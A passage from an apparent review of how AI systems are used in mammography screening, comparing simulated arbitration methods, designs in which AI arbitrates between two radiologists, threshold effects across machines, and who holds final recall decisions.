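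Developers could filter out particular kinds of false mark, most obviously calcifications, instead of raising the threshold for every mark. In the Norwegian review of false alarms, calcifications alone accounted for about 70% of the two AI systems' marks. Around a quarter of the calcifications were scattered throughout the breast. None of the 120 cancers in a comparison group had this pattern, so filtering it out would not have caused any of them to be missed.

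A broader filter would be risky because calcifications, the marks that irritate readers most, are also among the few early signs that people can see. In the study by Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 32 of the 61 cancers showed a visible sign two years before diagnosis, and in 17 of those 32, calcifications were the only sign.

Showing a confidence value for each mark would be easy, because Google's system already calculates a score for each box. The scores could help only if boxes on later cancers score higher than boxes on healthy tissue, and Warren and colleagues don't report whether they do. The Stockholm panels in ScreenTrustCAD had a score for every outline and still dismissed 95% of AI-only flags. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* describes an experiment on lung scans in which neither the kind of AI output nor the kind of introductory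 tutorial significantly changed the radiologists' assessments. With only 140 assessments, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Anyone with the London data could check this without a new reader study by comparing the box scores of the 80 cancers that panels dismissed and that were diagnosed later with those of the 2,307 false alarms that panels correctly overruled. A clear difference would justify testing the scores on panels.

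**Feedback to readers.** Readers learn to judge AI flags by finding out which ones were right, which would be very slow in ordinary work. A next-round cancer takes three years to appear, and each London reader helped dismiss only about eight of the 93 cancers, among roughly 480 AI-arm arbitrations. Readers would learn faster from a collection of old cases with known outcomes. The Shrewsbury and Telford unit does something similar with human flags when it discusses cancers that arbitration had dismissed, as part of its yearly review of interval cancers.

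But practice doesn't reliably help with the hardest cases. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, six readers read four sets of chest X-rays with computer marks. They dismissed 16 correct marks in the first two sets and 16 in the last two, most of them on nodules that were hard to see.

Services would also need a record of what their panels reject. AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR*, a report from the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, describes a pilot project to let radiologists log their rejections of AI findings in the hospital's image system. Sergey Morozov, one of the session's leaders, said that somebody must then check those rejections. Some in the audience worried that others could use a recorded disagreement against them. A radiologist with that worry might recall more women to be safe, which would raise false alarms without making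 anyone better at recognising cancer.

None of these remedies would do much for women whose cancer people can't see on a mammogram even when they know where it is. A programme could offer these women another kind of test, such as MRI, instead of asking a panel to judge the same images again. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues warn that offering one because of a high AI score alone would greatly increase recall. In London, it would have meant scanning the 2,400 women whose AI flags were overruled at arbitration, about 5% of everyone screened, to find at most 93 cancers.

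## What simulated arbitration can and cannot show

In the London study, pairs of readers decided every case that went to arbitration. Most research on AI as a second reader skips that step. Researchers run the AI system on old mammograms and compare its flags with the readers' recorded decisions. When the two disagree, the researchers have to assume what a panel would have decided, and that assumption can affect the results as much as the AI system does.

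Records do exist for some disagreements. Suppose a programme arbitrates only disagreements between its two human readers, and a simulation replaces the second reader with AI. The first reader and AI can then disagree in four ways:

| First reader | Original second reader | AI | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Flag | No panel decision, no recall |
| Flag | Flag | Pass | No panel decision, automatic recall |
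| Pass | Flag | Flag | A panel decision on the second reader's flag |
| Flag | Pass | Pass | A panel decision on the first reader's flag |

A programme that arbitrates every flag also has panel decisions for the second row, but no programme has them for the first row, the only one where AI can find a cancer that two readers missed.

### Reusing the historical decision

The simplest way to simulate arbitration is to reuse the decisions in old screening records. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) ran the AI system Mia on 275,900 examinations from Britain and Hungary. When Mia disagreed with the first reader, they used the arbitration panel's recorded decision if there was one and the second reader's opinion if there wasn't. But when no panel had met, the two readers had agreed, so the second reader's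 opinion always overruled Mia.

Simulated arbitration removed most of the extra detections AI might have added. Mia flagged 111 of the 373 interval cancers, and the simulated process recalled 27 of those (24%). Mia also flagged 177 of the 631 next-round cancers, of which the process recalled 37 (21%). Overall detection stayed within the study's 10% margin of ordinary double reading, and recall was the same or lower. The arbitration rate rose from 3.3% to 12.3%.

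Sharma and colleagues call their detection results a lower bound, and live use partly supports this. Reviewers who looked at AI-only flags found 24 extra cancers in Hungary and 11 in Aberdeen. A simulation that reused the historical decisions would have counted all 35 as missed. According to de Vries and colleagues, ordinary arbitration had already dismissed four of the 11 Aberdeen cancers. Reviewers reversed those decisions after seeing the AI flag.

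But the third row of the table could make this lower bound too high, because the method there applies a panel's decision about a colleague's flag to an AI flag. If panels take colleagues more seriously than AI, then in live use they would decide not to recall some of these women and miss cancers that the second reader had caught. In the English trial described earlier, the second reader alone picked up 8.9% of the cancers, so this group isn't negligible.

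A programme can avoid the missing decisions by changing the workflow. In *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025) simulated a workflow in which AI serves as the second reader only when it agrees with the first. If they disagree, a second person reads the mammogram and ordinary double reading continues, so the outcome can be taken from the old records. Across 306,839 British examinations, cancer detection was 8.0 per 1,000, compared with 8.1 for double reading, while recall fell from 4.4% to 4.1% and workload fell by 42.5%.

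Calculating these figures doesn't require inventing panel decisions, but it does require assuming that second readers would decide the same way if they knew AI had disagreed with the first reader. The drawback is that AI can hardly ever lead to the detection of a cancer that both readers missed. AI flagged 41% of the interval cancers in this study, and Oberije and colleagues suggest separately reviewing cases that only AI flagged to find some of these cancers. They used centres with both retrospective and live data to estimate the possible gain, because retrospective data alone can't show it.

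### Recalling every flag

Researchers can also leave the panel out and treat every flag as a recall. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* did this for 22,673 Swiss examinations, using AI alone. With one threshold for all machines, AI flagged 18.6% of women, six times the programme's actual recall rate of 3.1%. Separate thresholds for the three types of mammography machine lowered this to 12.7%.

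The simulation also assumed that further tests would find every cancer AI had flagged, including 10 of the 15 interval cancers. Even so, the single threshold detected slightly fewer cancers than the human readers (4.8 against 5.1 per 1,000) because AI missed 16 of the 115 cancers that screening had found. The researchers acknowledge that recalling women this way would be unethical and illegal. They used the method to choose thresholds, and the flagged share better indicates the panel's possible workload than the future recall rate.

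Kelly and colleagues used a milder version, in which a cancer counted as detected if either the first reader or AI flagged it. Under this rule, replacing the second reader with AI raised detection by 17.7% at services that arbitrate every recall and by 20.2% at those that arbitrate only disagreements. In the London reader study, which used the same AI system, the AI arm flagged 17% more cancers than the human arm before arbitration but recalled only 2.6% more after it. The simulation was right about the increase in flagged cancers, but that increase was a poor guide to how many cancers the whole process would detect.

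Reviews that combine simulations can hide these differences. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies, most of them simulations. Where AI acted as an independent reader, recall was 1.12 times as high as with ordinary double reading (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.39). They attribute the variation to thresholds and arbitration rules. Some studies counted a woman as recalled if either reader flagged her, and others simulated an arbitrator, so the average partly reflects how many studies used each method.

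### Letting a modelled third reader decide

A third method simulates an arbitrator who is as accurate as the real one. For each unresolved disagreement, the computer looks up whether the woman had cancer. It recalls her with a probability equal to the real arbitrator's sensitivity if she did, or one minus the arbitrator's specificity if she didn't.

In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024) studied 249,402 examinations from southern Denmark. They used the real arbitration decision where one existed and a modelled one where it didn't.

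| | Ordinary double reading | AI replaces first reader | AI replaces second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.03 | 6.09 | 5.91 |
| Change in sensitivity | – | No clear change | −1.6 points |
| Change in recalls | – | No clear change | −2.2% |
| Change in arbitration rate | – | +1.0 points | +1.2 points |

The AI system, its threshold and the arbitration method were the same in both AI columns. The results differ because the second readers in this region were more experienced and accurate, so replacing them lost more accuracy. A simulation that replaces only one of the two readers could therefore mislead a service that plans to replace the other.

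Elhakim and colleagues criticise two other ways of handling missing decisions. Dropping the unresolved disagreements leaves a selected sample, and reusing the second reader's opinion makes the AI workflow look more like ordinary double reading than it would be. Both criticisms are fair, but modelling the arbitrator also has a problem, which is easier to see in an Australian simulation.

Researchers in the state of Victoria tested an AI reader on 149,105 screening episodes. They gave the simulated third reader the same recall rates as the programme's real third readers, who had recalled 97.5% of the women with cancer whom they saw and 43.7% of those without. When AI replaced one of the first two readers at random, the simulated programme found 33 more cancers (3.1%) and raised 354 fewer false alarms (6%), but it needed 11.6% more third readings.

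The modelled third reader's 97.5% chance of recognising a cancer comes from disagreements between two radiologists, one of whom had seen something suspicious. When AI alone flags a cancer, both radiologists may have missed it, and a third is likely to find it hard to see too. The London pairs recalled only about a quarter of the women with interval cancers that AI had flagged. The Victorian team gave as one reason for not reusing the earlier readers' decisions that a cancer that is difficult for one reader is usually difficult for others, but their model still applied the 97.5% to every cancer, however subtle.

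The team also modelled automation bias, in five pathways:

- AI reads alone.
- One person reads with AI support.
- AI replaces one of two readers.
- AI settles the clearest cases, and people read the rest.
- AI decides whether a mammogram gets one human reader or two.

In the pathways where people could see the AI output, the simulation changed up to half of the human decisions that differed from AI's so that they matched. One version changed decisions whether AI was right or wrong, another only when AI was right, and a third only when AI was wrong.

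The effect on sensitivity depended on how many people saw the AI output. When AI determined the number of readers and everyone saw its output, sensitivity could rise or fall by more than five percentage points. When AI replaced a reader, only the arbitrator saw its output. Sensitivity would not have fallen below that of ordinary double reading until the arbitrator followed the AI output in about 30% of the cases where they disagreed with it.

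That is reassuring about panels that trust AI too much. However, the modelled arbitrator starts from the real third reader's accuracy and can only move towards AI. The simulation has no setting for a panel that moves the other way by giving an AI flag less weight than a colleague's, as panels did in Stockholm and London.

### Assigning recall probabilities

Instead of choosing one arbitrator, researchers can try a range of recall probabilities and see how much the result changes. The calculation is:

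**Expected recalls = settled recalls + (size of group 1 × its recall probability) + (size of group 2 × its recall probability) + …**

Settled recalls are those that need no assumption, such as recalls of women whom both the first reader and AI flagged in a programme that arbitrates only disagreements. Each group contains one kind of unresolved disagreement. The expected number of cancers recalled is the sum over only the groups of women with cancer, plus the cancers among settled recalls.

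In the invented programme of 10,000 women, the first reader and AI each flag 450 examinations, including 100 that both flag. The programme recalls these 100 women without a panel, and 40 of them have cancer. AI alone flags 350 women, 10 of them with cancer, and the reader alone flags 350, eight of them with cancer. If the panel recalls 90% of the women with cancer and 35% of the others among those flagged only by the reader, it recalls 8 × 0.9 + 342 × 0.35, or about 127 women, about seven of them with cancer. Adding the 100 women recalled without a panel gives about 227 recalls before the panel considers any examination flagged only by AI.

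| Assumption about AI-only flags | Recalls from AI-only flags | Total recalls | Cancers recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel dismisses all | 0 | 227 (2.3%) | 47 |
| Panel recalls 40% of cancers, 5% of others | 4 + 17 = 21 | 248 (2.5%) | 51 |
| Panel treats them like the reader's flags | 9 + 119 = 128 | 355 (3.5%) | 56 |
| Panel recalls all | 350 | 577 (5.8%) | 57 |

Every row uses the same mammograms, reader and AI system. Someone could choose the third row to make AI look good at finding cancer, or the second to show that it reduces recall.

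Cancers and non-cancers need separate recall probabilities because panels can partly tell them apart. In the second row, the panel recalls 21 of the 350 women, or 6%. If the simulation applied 6% to everyone, it would still give 21 recalls on average, but they would include only 0.6 cancers instead of four.

Researchers usually simulate a random decision for each woman and repeat the process many times. The average approaches the result of the formula, and the spread shows how much the result could vary by chance, but it doesn't include any error in the probabilities themselves. The Victorian simulation, repeated 1,000 times, gave a sensitivity of 82.3% with a confidence interval of 81.5% to 83.1%, which would be just as narrow if the 97.5% probability were badly wrong.

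Marinovich and colleagues (2024), in *Simulated arbitration of discordance between radiologists and artificial intelligence interpretation*, instead varied the recall probabilities for screen-detected cancers, interval cancers and women without cancer across 1,000 simulations. They used 108,970 screens from Western Australia, including 20,120 on which AI and a radiologist disagreed and no panel had settled the disagreement.

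Even a panel that recalled every woman with cancer would have raised detection only from 6.97 to 7.30 per 1,000, or about 36 more cancers in the whole group. To be 95% sure of beating the existing programme, a panel that recalled all the screen-detected cancers would also have had to recall at least 63% of the interval cancers. A panel that recalled only 80% of the screen-detected cancers would have needed 91% of the interval cancers. The recall rate depended almost entirely on how many women without cancer the panel recalled, and exceeded the programme's 3.38% once the panel recalled more than 6.5% of them.

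These thresholds can be compared with what panels do. The London pairs recalled 24% of AI-flagged interval cancers, far below the 63% threshold. The published thresholds imply that the unresolved disagreements in Western Australia included roughly 90 interval cancers. A panel that recalled a quarter of those and every screen-detected cancer would have a detection rate of about 6.7 per 1,000, slightly lower than the programme's rate without AI.

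The comparison is more favourable for recall. Among women with AI-only flags and no cancer found at the time, reviewers recalled about 2% in the Hungarian service described by Ng and colleagues, 3% in Aberdeen, 4% in Stockholm and 16% in the German unit. The first three are below the 6.5% limit. At the German rate, recall in Western Australia would rise to about 5.2%. This is only a rough guide, because the 20,120 disagreements also include some women whom both radiologists wanted to recall but AI did not flag.

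### Treating an AI flag like a colleague's

We can use the London data to directly test the assumption behind a modelled arbitrator. At centre 2, the pairs arbitrated every flag in both arms, so we can apply the share of flagged women they recalled in the human arm to the flags in the AI arm, then compare this prediction with the number they actually recalled. The counts below come from Warren and colleagues, and those for women without cancer are approximate.

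| Centre 2 | Recalled in human arm | Flagged in AI arm | Predicted recalls | Actual recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancer | 165 of 183 (90%) | 182 | 164 | 166 |
| Interval or next-round cancer | 14 of 29 (48%) | 63 | 30 | 15 |
| No cancer | 760 of 2,350 (32%) | 2,880 | 930 | 770 |

The prediction was almost exact for screen-detected cancers, which most readers can see, but it was twice the true number for later cancers. According to the prediction, AI would add about 15 detected cancers and about 170 false alarms at this centre. It actually added two detected cancers and about 10 false alarms. The predicted recall rate was 5.0%, and the actual rate was 4.2%.

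Simulations that assumed a panel treats an AI flag like a colleague's overestimated both cancer detection and recalls. A service relying on them could adopt AI for a gain in detection that its panel won't deliver, or reject it over false alarms that the panel would have stopped.

The flagged cases also differed between the arms, so this result doesn't prove that the pairs mistrusted AI. Whatever the cause, a simulation's copied probabilities are wrong. They could also be wrong because of how people use AI advice. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew, although both came partly from the same evidence.

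Reusing historical decisions came closer to the London pairs' results for the later cancers. In the simulation by Sharma and colleagues, 24% of AI-flagged interval cancers and 21% of AI-flagged next-round cancers ended in recall, while the London pairs recalled 24% of each. The similarity may be partly chance, since the AI systems and services differed. In the one screening year for which the simulation had more complete follow-up, only 12% and 15% ended in recall.

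### Replacing assumptions with measurements

A service can combine simulation with a real panel. Researchers in Aberdeen paired live reviews of AI-only flags with 17 simulated workflows in which AI took over some of the second readings. The main workflow raised detection by 10.4% with almost no change in recall. The estimated reduction in readings depended on how many people reviewed each AI-only flag. It was 31% with one person, 25% with two and 19% with three.

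The live part of that study provided the decisions missing from old records. The simulated part still assumed that readers would behave the same with AI as their actual second reader, and that a change in workload wouldn't affect their accuracy.

A service that can't run a full trial could measure its own recall probabilities by having its panel review a sample of AI-only flags. The probability for women without cancer is easier to estimate. If a panel reviewed 400 flags and recalled 5%, the 95% confidence interval would be about 3% to 7%, which is precise enough to plan clinic appointments. Estimating the probability for women with cancer would take years, because AI-only flags yield few cancers and those the panel dismisses come to light only later.

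## Using AI as the arbitrator between two human readers

When AI is the arbitrator, two people read the mammogram, and the software's output decides some or all of the cases on which they disagree. This differs from using AI as a reader or to inform a panel, where people still settle the disagreements.

AI can arbitrate between two human readers in three ways. In a tie-break, AI decides every disagreement. When one radiologist flags an examination and the other passes it, the programme recalls the woman if AI also flags it and sends her a normal result if it doesn't. In a filter, AI dismisses the disagreements with the lowest scores and a human panel decides the rest. In a re-check, people arbitrate as usual, and AI then cancels some of their recalls.

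A tie-break gives the same result as a majority vote among three readers. If both radiologists judge an examination normal, there is no tie to break, so an AI arbitrator can't find a cancer they both missed. A filter or a re-check can't add any recalls.

All three designs also keep both human readings, so they save less time than an AI second reader. At the London centre where Warren and colleagues studied disagreements-only arbitration, arbitration took about 9% of reader time before AI. An AI tie-break would save that 9%. Warren and colleagues report that replacing the second reader saves 36%, or 33% if total reader time includes arbitrations.

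### Why accuracy on disagreements matters

If a programme recalls every woman whom both readers flag and lets AI decide the disagreements, then:

**Sensitivity = share of cancers that both readers flag + (share that only one reader flags × AI's flag rate among those)**

When AI only settles disagreements between two readers, its accuracy on cancers where they agree doesn't affect the outcome. A cancer that both readers flagged is still detected if AI misses it, and one that both missed is still missed if AI flags it.

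An AI system with better overall accuracy can be a worse arbitrator, because an arbitrator decides only the cases where the two readers disagree. In Norway, Martiniussen and colleagues found that both radiologists had flagged 77% of screen-detected cancers and only one had flagged the other 23%. Suppose one AI system flags 98% of the first group and 50% of the second, and another flags 78% and 90%. The first system flags 87% of all these cancers and the second flags 81%. As arbitrators, the first would keep 88.5% of the cancers (77% + 23% × 0.5) and the second 97.7%.

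Dembrower and colleagues' consensus analysis of the Stockholm trial ScreenTrustCAD included 235 cancers. Both radiologists had flagged 146 (62%), one had flagged 70 (30%) and neither had flagged 19 (8%). AI flagged 137 (94%) of the cancers that both had flagged and 61 (87%) of those that only one had flagged. Using AI to break ties would therefore have kept 88% of the known cancers (62% + 30% × 0.87), if the agreed cases had ended as they did. The 87% has a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 93%.

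The same formula gives the false-alarm rate when applied to women without cancer, but here the overall figure is much more misleading. AI flagged 5.1% of all the Stockholm women without a known cancer, but 24% of those on whom the radiologists disagreed (571 of 2,420). Applying the overall rate to the disagreements would predict 123 false alarms from a tie-break, not 571. One radiologist had found something suspicious on each of these mammograms, and the software often flags them too.

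The cancers that AI misses also seem to be concentrated among cases that radiologists find doubtful. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested a threshold that classed the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations as negative. These included 107 of the 5,977 screen-detected cancers (1.8%). Both radiologists had given an interpretation score above 2 to just 12 of the 107. The miss rate could therefore be considerably higher among the cancers that an arbitrator has to judge than the 1.8% across all cancers.

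### Trying the designs on Stockholm's disagreements

The two Stockholm radiologists disagreed on 2,490 examinations. AI also flagged 632 of these and passed the other 1,858. The panel's decisions allow a comparison of all three designs:

| Who decides | Cases the panel discusses | Women recalled | Known cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel alone decides | 2,490 | 507 | 70 |
| Tie-break: AI decides | 0 | 632 | 61, plus any among 388 women the panel dismissed |
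| Filter: AI dismisses its negatives, panel decides the rest | 632 | 244 | 61 |
| Re-check: panel decides, AI cancels its negatives | 2,490 | 244 | 61 |

The tie-break recalls 125 more women than the panel did and finds nine fewer of the known cancers. But it would recall 388 women whom AI and one radiologist had flagged and the panel had dismissed. These women had no further tests in the trial, so any cancers they had are missing from the table. If nine of them (2.3%) had cancer, the tie-break would find as many cancers as the panel. Matching the panel's PPV of 14% would take 26. The panel and AI both dismissed another 1,595 women, and any cancers among those would not affect the comparison because both methods would miss them.

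Nine hidden cancers is plausible. In London, the pairs of readers overruled AI flags for 2,400 women, 93 of whom (3.9%) were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months of the mammogram. At that rate, 15 of the 388 would have cancer. AI had marked the right place in only 57% of the London cancers with a known location, which would reduce the 15 to about nine, and further tests might not have found all nine so early. But a radiologist had also flagged each of the 388, unlike many of the London cases, so cancer may be more common among them. The tie-break could find slightly more or slightly fewer cancers than the panel, but it would recall more women either way.

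The filter's effects are easier to predict. It cuts the panel's caseload by three-quarters, which would have saved about 62 hours of meetings at two minutes per discussion. It avoids 263 recalls but misses nine known cancers, about eight of them invasive, which works out to 29 recalls avoided for each cancer missed.

The filter and the re-check give identical results because both recall a woman only if the panel and AI agree that she needs it. Only the filter saves panel time. With the re-check, however, the panel has already recorded why it wants to recall the woman, so someone could compare that reason with the AI output before cancelling the recall.

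None of the designs would have found the 19 cancers that only AI flagged, which were the main gain from having AI as a reader in Stockholm. A programme that uses AI solely as an arbitrator would miss such cancers.

Another flaw in the comparison is that the Stockholm panel saw the AI scores and outlines. The first row of the table therefore describes a panel with AI support, and no recalculation can correct for that. If AI flags persuaded the panel to recall some of the 61 women with cancer, a panel without AI would have found fewer than 70 cancers, and the tie-break would compare better with it. If the absence of an AI flag persuaded the panel to dismiss some of the 1,858, a panel without AI might have recalled more women and found more cancers.

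In the Aberdeen study by de Vries and colleagues, the ordinary arbitration panel did not see the AI output. The panel dismissed four women with cancer who were recalled after later AI-prompted reviews. An AI tie-break would probably have recalled them straight away. Four cancers among 10,889 women are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that AI could improve on a panel that doesn't see its output.

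### How much a filter could safely dismiss

The Stockholm filter dismissed every disagreement that AI had not flagged. A less strict filter would dismiss only those with low AI scores. Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022), in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, provide data for estimating the effect. They ran Transpara on 122,969 Norwegian examinations and simulated 11 ways of combining it with radiologists' readings.

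In three of these scenarios, AI classed low-scoring examinations as negative before anyone read them. The simulation used the consensus meetings' recorded decisions, so the recalls and cancers lost would be the same if AI dismissed those examinations just before the meeting. The scenarios therefore also show what a filter would do, although a filter would save none of the reading. Compared with ordinary double reading, which led to 10,790 consensus cases, 3,896 recalls and 752 screen-detected cancers, the changes are:

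| AI scores dismissed | Fewer consensus cases | Fewer recalls | Cancers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 2,835 (26%) | 695 (18%) | 17 (2.3%) |
| 1 to 7 | 4,896 (45%) | 1,332 (34%) | 33 (4.4%) |
| 1 to 9 | 7,985 (74%) | 2,459 (63%) | 99 (13.2%) |

The number of recalls avoided per cancer missed falls steeply at the top of the scale. Dismissing scores of 1 to 5 avoids 41 recalls for each cancer missed. Raising the cutoff from 7 to 9 avoids another 1,127 recalls but misses 66 more cancers, which is only 17 recalls avoided per additional cancer missed.

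These figures include examinations that both radiologists had flagged, which an arbitrator of disagreements would not review. Two other scenarios help separate some of these out. In both, the first radiologist read every examination and the second read only the higher-scoring ones, so the only cases lost were low-scoring ones that only the second radiologist had flagged.

There were 1,107 such cases with scores of 1 to 5. The meetings had recalled 147 of them (13%), and five of the recalled women had cancer (3.4%). The Stockholm panel's figures were almost the same, at 14% and 3.4%, for flags from one radiologist that AI didn't support. Widening the range to scores of 1 to 7 gave 1,910 cases, 282 recalls and six cancers.

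If the cases flagged only by the first radiologist were similar, a filter that dismissed only disagreements scoring 1 to 7 would remove about 3,800 cases from discussion at meetings, or 35% of the caseload. It would avoid about 560 recalls and lose about 12 of the 752 cancers. Both radiologists would then have flagged most of the 33 cancers lost in the table's middle row. A filter limited to low-scoring disagreements therefore looks much safer than one that can overrule two radiologists who agree, although the estimate assumes that meeting decisions on the remaining cases would not change.

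A filter could also work in the opposite direction. Warren and colleagues suggest recalling cases with very high AI confidence without arbitration. The Swedish MASAI trial gives some idea of how many recalls this could add. Its radiologists did not recall 301 high-scoring women, and recalling them automatically would have raised the AI group's 861 recalls by about a third, probably for little gain.

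### Re-checking women already chosen for recall

The most detailed test of a re-check is now fairly old. In *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*, Kerschke, Weigel and colleagues (2021) studied 2,257 examinations from Münster, Germany, of women who were screened between 2011 and 2013 and recalled after double reading and a consensus conference. The researchers had two years of follow-up. Some of them worked for ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara.

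A reader located each recalled spot on the old mammogram, and Transpara scored it. The software shows no score for the least suspicious spots, so the researchers counted these as zero. They calculated what would have happened if AI had cancelled the recall of every woman whose recalled spots all scored zero.

AI would have cancelled 608 recalls, of which 592 were false positives (30.1% of all false-positive recalls) and 16 were of women with cancer. PPV would have risen from 12.8% to 16.5%. Lesion-level sensitivity would have fallen from 96.7% to 91.1%, with 17 malignant lesions missed, ten of them invasive and seven DCIS. This was the most lenient setting, so a higher cut-off would have missed more cancers.

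The results differed greatly by type of finding. Among women recalled only for masses, AI missed two of the 135 cancers that the readers had recalled and would have spared 202 women a false alarm. Among women recalled only for calcifications, it missed 10 of 154 cancers and would have spared only 90 women a false alarm. Re-checking only masses would therefore have missed far fewer cancers for each false alarm avoided. But the researchers compared many cut-offs and subgroups at a single screening unit, so a difference this large would need confirming elsewhere.

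Two more recent studies allow a similar calculation. The figures for Dembrower and colleagues and Lehnen and colleagues here include only women whom at least one radiologist had flagged:

| Study | AI cancels the recall if | False-positive recalls avoided | Cancers lost | Avoided per cancer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerschke and colleagues | no recalled spot has a score | 592 of 1,969 (30%) | 16 of 288 (6%) | 37 |
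| Dembrower and colleagues | AI did not flag the examination | 605 of 1,051 (58%) | 18 of 216 (8%) | 34 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | the examination scores below 10 | 401 of 584 (69%) | 13 of 105 (12%) | 31 |

The two newer systems would have avoided a much larger share of the false alarms but missed a larger share of the cancers. The number of false alarms avoided per cancer missed is similar in all three studies. Stricter settings usually avoid fewer false alarms per cancer missed, so the similar ratio may reflect some improvement in the software. In the two newer studies, the panels had access to the AI output and still recalled the women the AI would not have, so they had in effect judged that finding one more cancer was worth about 30 false alarms.

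Some of the cancers lost would have been dangerous. Four of the 13 in the study by Lehnen and colleagues were triple-negative, an aggressive type that lacks the three receptors many breast cancer drugs target. Eight of the 13 scored 9, so a slightly lower cut-off would have kept them. But three of the four triple-negative cancers scored 7 or less.

The Münster study also showed a problem for any AI arbitrator. Readers disagree about a particular spot, but many AI systems decide whether to flag the whole examination. In one of the Münster cases, Transpara gave no score to an invasive cancer but marked harmless calcifications elsewhere, which raised the examination's overall score to 9 out of 10. An arbitrator using the overall score might have upheld the recall for the wrong reason, and further tests could then have concentrated on the calcifications.

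Using spot scores avoids that mistake, but readers have to show the software which spots to score. Transpara marked only 223 of the 295 recalled malignant lesions by itself. It scored another 55 only when a reader clicked on them. If it had cancelled every recall for a spot it hadn't marked, it would have missed 72 of the 295 lesions (24%) instead of 17. An AI arbitrator would therefore need the readers to record the exact position of each finding, at least with software like this.

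### Whether anyone has tested an AI arbitrator

Some press coverage gives the impression that the NHS has already tested AI as the arbitrator between two human readers. Imperial College London's press release on the 2026 research, *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* (O'Hare), describes arbitration as a third reader making the final decision. It then says this was the first use of AI in that scenario and that AI "fared comparably to the humans". HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* (2026) goes further and says that AI performed comparably to human arbitrators.

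In the NHS AIMS reader study, AI was only a second reader, and pairs of human readers made every arbitration decision. Results for the whole screening process were comparable with and without an AI reader, but they do not measure how well AI would settle a disagreement between two people.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a prospective test of AI as an arbitrator. Simulations have mostly left it out too. None of the 11 scenarios that Larsen and colleagues simulated includes an AI arbitrator, and neither do the 17 workflows in the Aberdeen study by de Vries and colleagues. De Vries's team chose its workflows partly to fit the preferences of readers and of women attending screening, who wanted AI to support human decisions instead of replacing them. EDITH, a British trial of several AI tools at 30 sites, may not test an AI arbitrator either. In Imperial's press release,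 the radiologist Fiona Gilbert says the arbitration research will help EDITH decide what to do when a person passes a case and AI flags it, a situation where AI is acting as a reader.

A fair test would have a panel decide each disagreement without seeing the AI output, while the software recorded its own decision. The programme would then recall every woman selected for recall by either the panel or the AI. Further tests would show which cancers each had missed. Cancers that both missed would remain hidden, but they would count equally against both. With Stockholm's numbers, such a trial would recall 895 women instead of 507, so 388 women would have tests that the panel considered unnecessary.

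## Who holds the final recall decision

In England, Norway, Sweden and Germany, people make the final recall decision, even at sites where AI acts as a reader. AI can still strongly influence that decision without formal authority over it, because it can affect which cases reach the panel and what the panel sees. A panel can't recall a woman whose case never reaches it, so whoever sets the AI threshold also influences who can be recalled.

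### Who decides in four countries

| | Cases that go to arbitration | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| England | Disagreements only, or every recall, depending on the centre | A third reader alone, or a group |
| Norway | Any examination that either radiologist scores 2 or higher | At least two radiologists |
| Sweden | Any examination that either radiologist flags | Two radiologists |
| Germany | Any examination that either reader flags | Both original readers and a head radiologist |

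England leaves the most to local choice. Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2021), in *Breast screening reporting and arbitration*, surveyed 49 British units and found that services varied in how they reached recall decisions.

In Norway, if the radiologists at a consensus meeting disagree, they ask a third. In the Swedish procedure that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues describe, two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman or send her a "healthy letter", so there is no majority if they disagree. A German panel of three can't tie, but we can't tell from its size alone whether the majority or the head radiologist makes the final decision.

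The number of people needed to dismiss an AI flag depends partly on when the flag appears. In the German PRAIM study, a radiologist who saw an alert could reject it alone. The examination then went to a panel only if the other reader flagged it. In Stockholm, where AI counted as a reader, every AI flag went to two radiologists. In England, a third reader can also dismiss an AI flag alone, but if only AI flagged the examination, the first reader has already passed it.

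AI would hold formal authority only as an arbitrator, for example in a tie-break.

### How the threshold affects what the panel sees

Managers sometimes set the threshold for reasons unrelated to any particular woman. The stricter threshold that Ng and colleagues describe in Hungary was a reasonable response to workload, but it meant that some examinations that would have had an extra review in the pilot no longer got one.

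The X-ray machine can matter as much as the threshold. In the Swiss study *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, the median AI score was 10 out of 100 on Siemens machines and 3 on Philips machines. The researchers compared one threshold for all machines with a separate threshold for each:

| Machine | Flagged, common threshold | Screen-detected cancers not flagged | Flagged, own threshold | Screen-detected cancers not flagged |
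|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 2 of 62 | 12.9% | 4 of 62 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 12 of 33 | 8.4% | 8 of 33 |
| GE | 22.7% | 2 of 20 | 17.2% | 2 of 20 |

With the common threshold, AI would have failed to flag more than a third of the cancers on Philips images. If a programme used these flags to choose cases for its panel, a woman's chance of having her case discussed would depend partly on the machine at her local site. A panel that saw the scores could also misjudge a case that a human had flagged, because a score of 16 is low for a Siemens image but high for a Philips one.

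### What EU law and the European guidelines require

EU law regulates AI software for breast screening mainly as a medical device. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, a manufacturer must state what its software is for and show that it is safe and works for that purpose. Software that informs diagnosis generally needs an independent assessment before it goes on sale. The regulation doesn't set the number of radiologists on a panel or determine whose opinion prevails.

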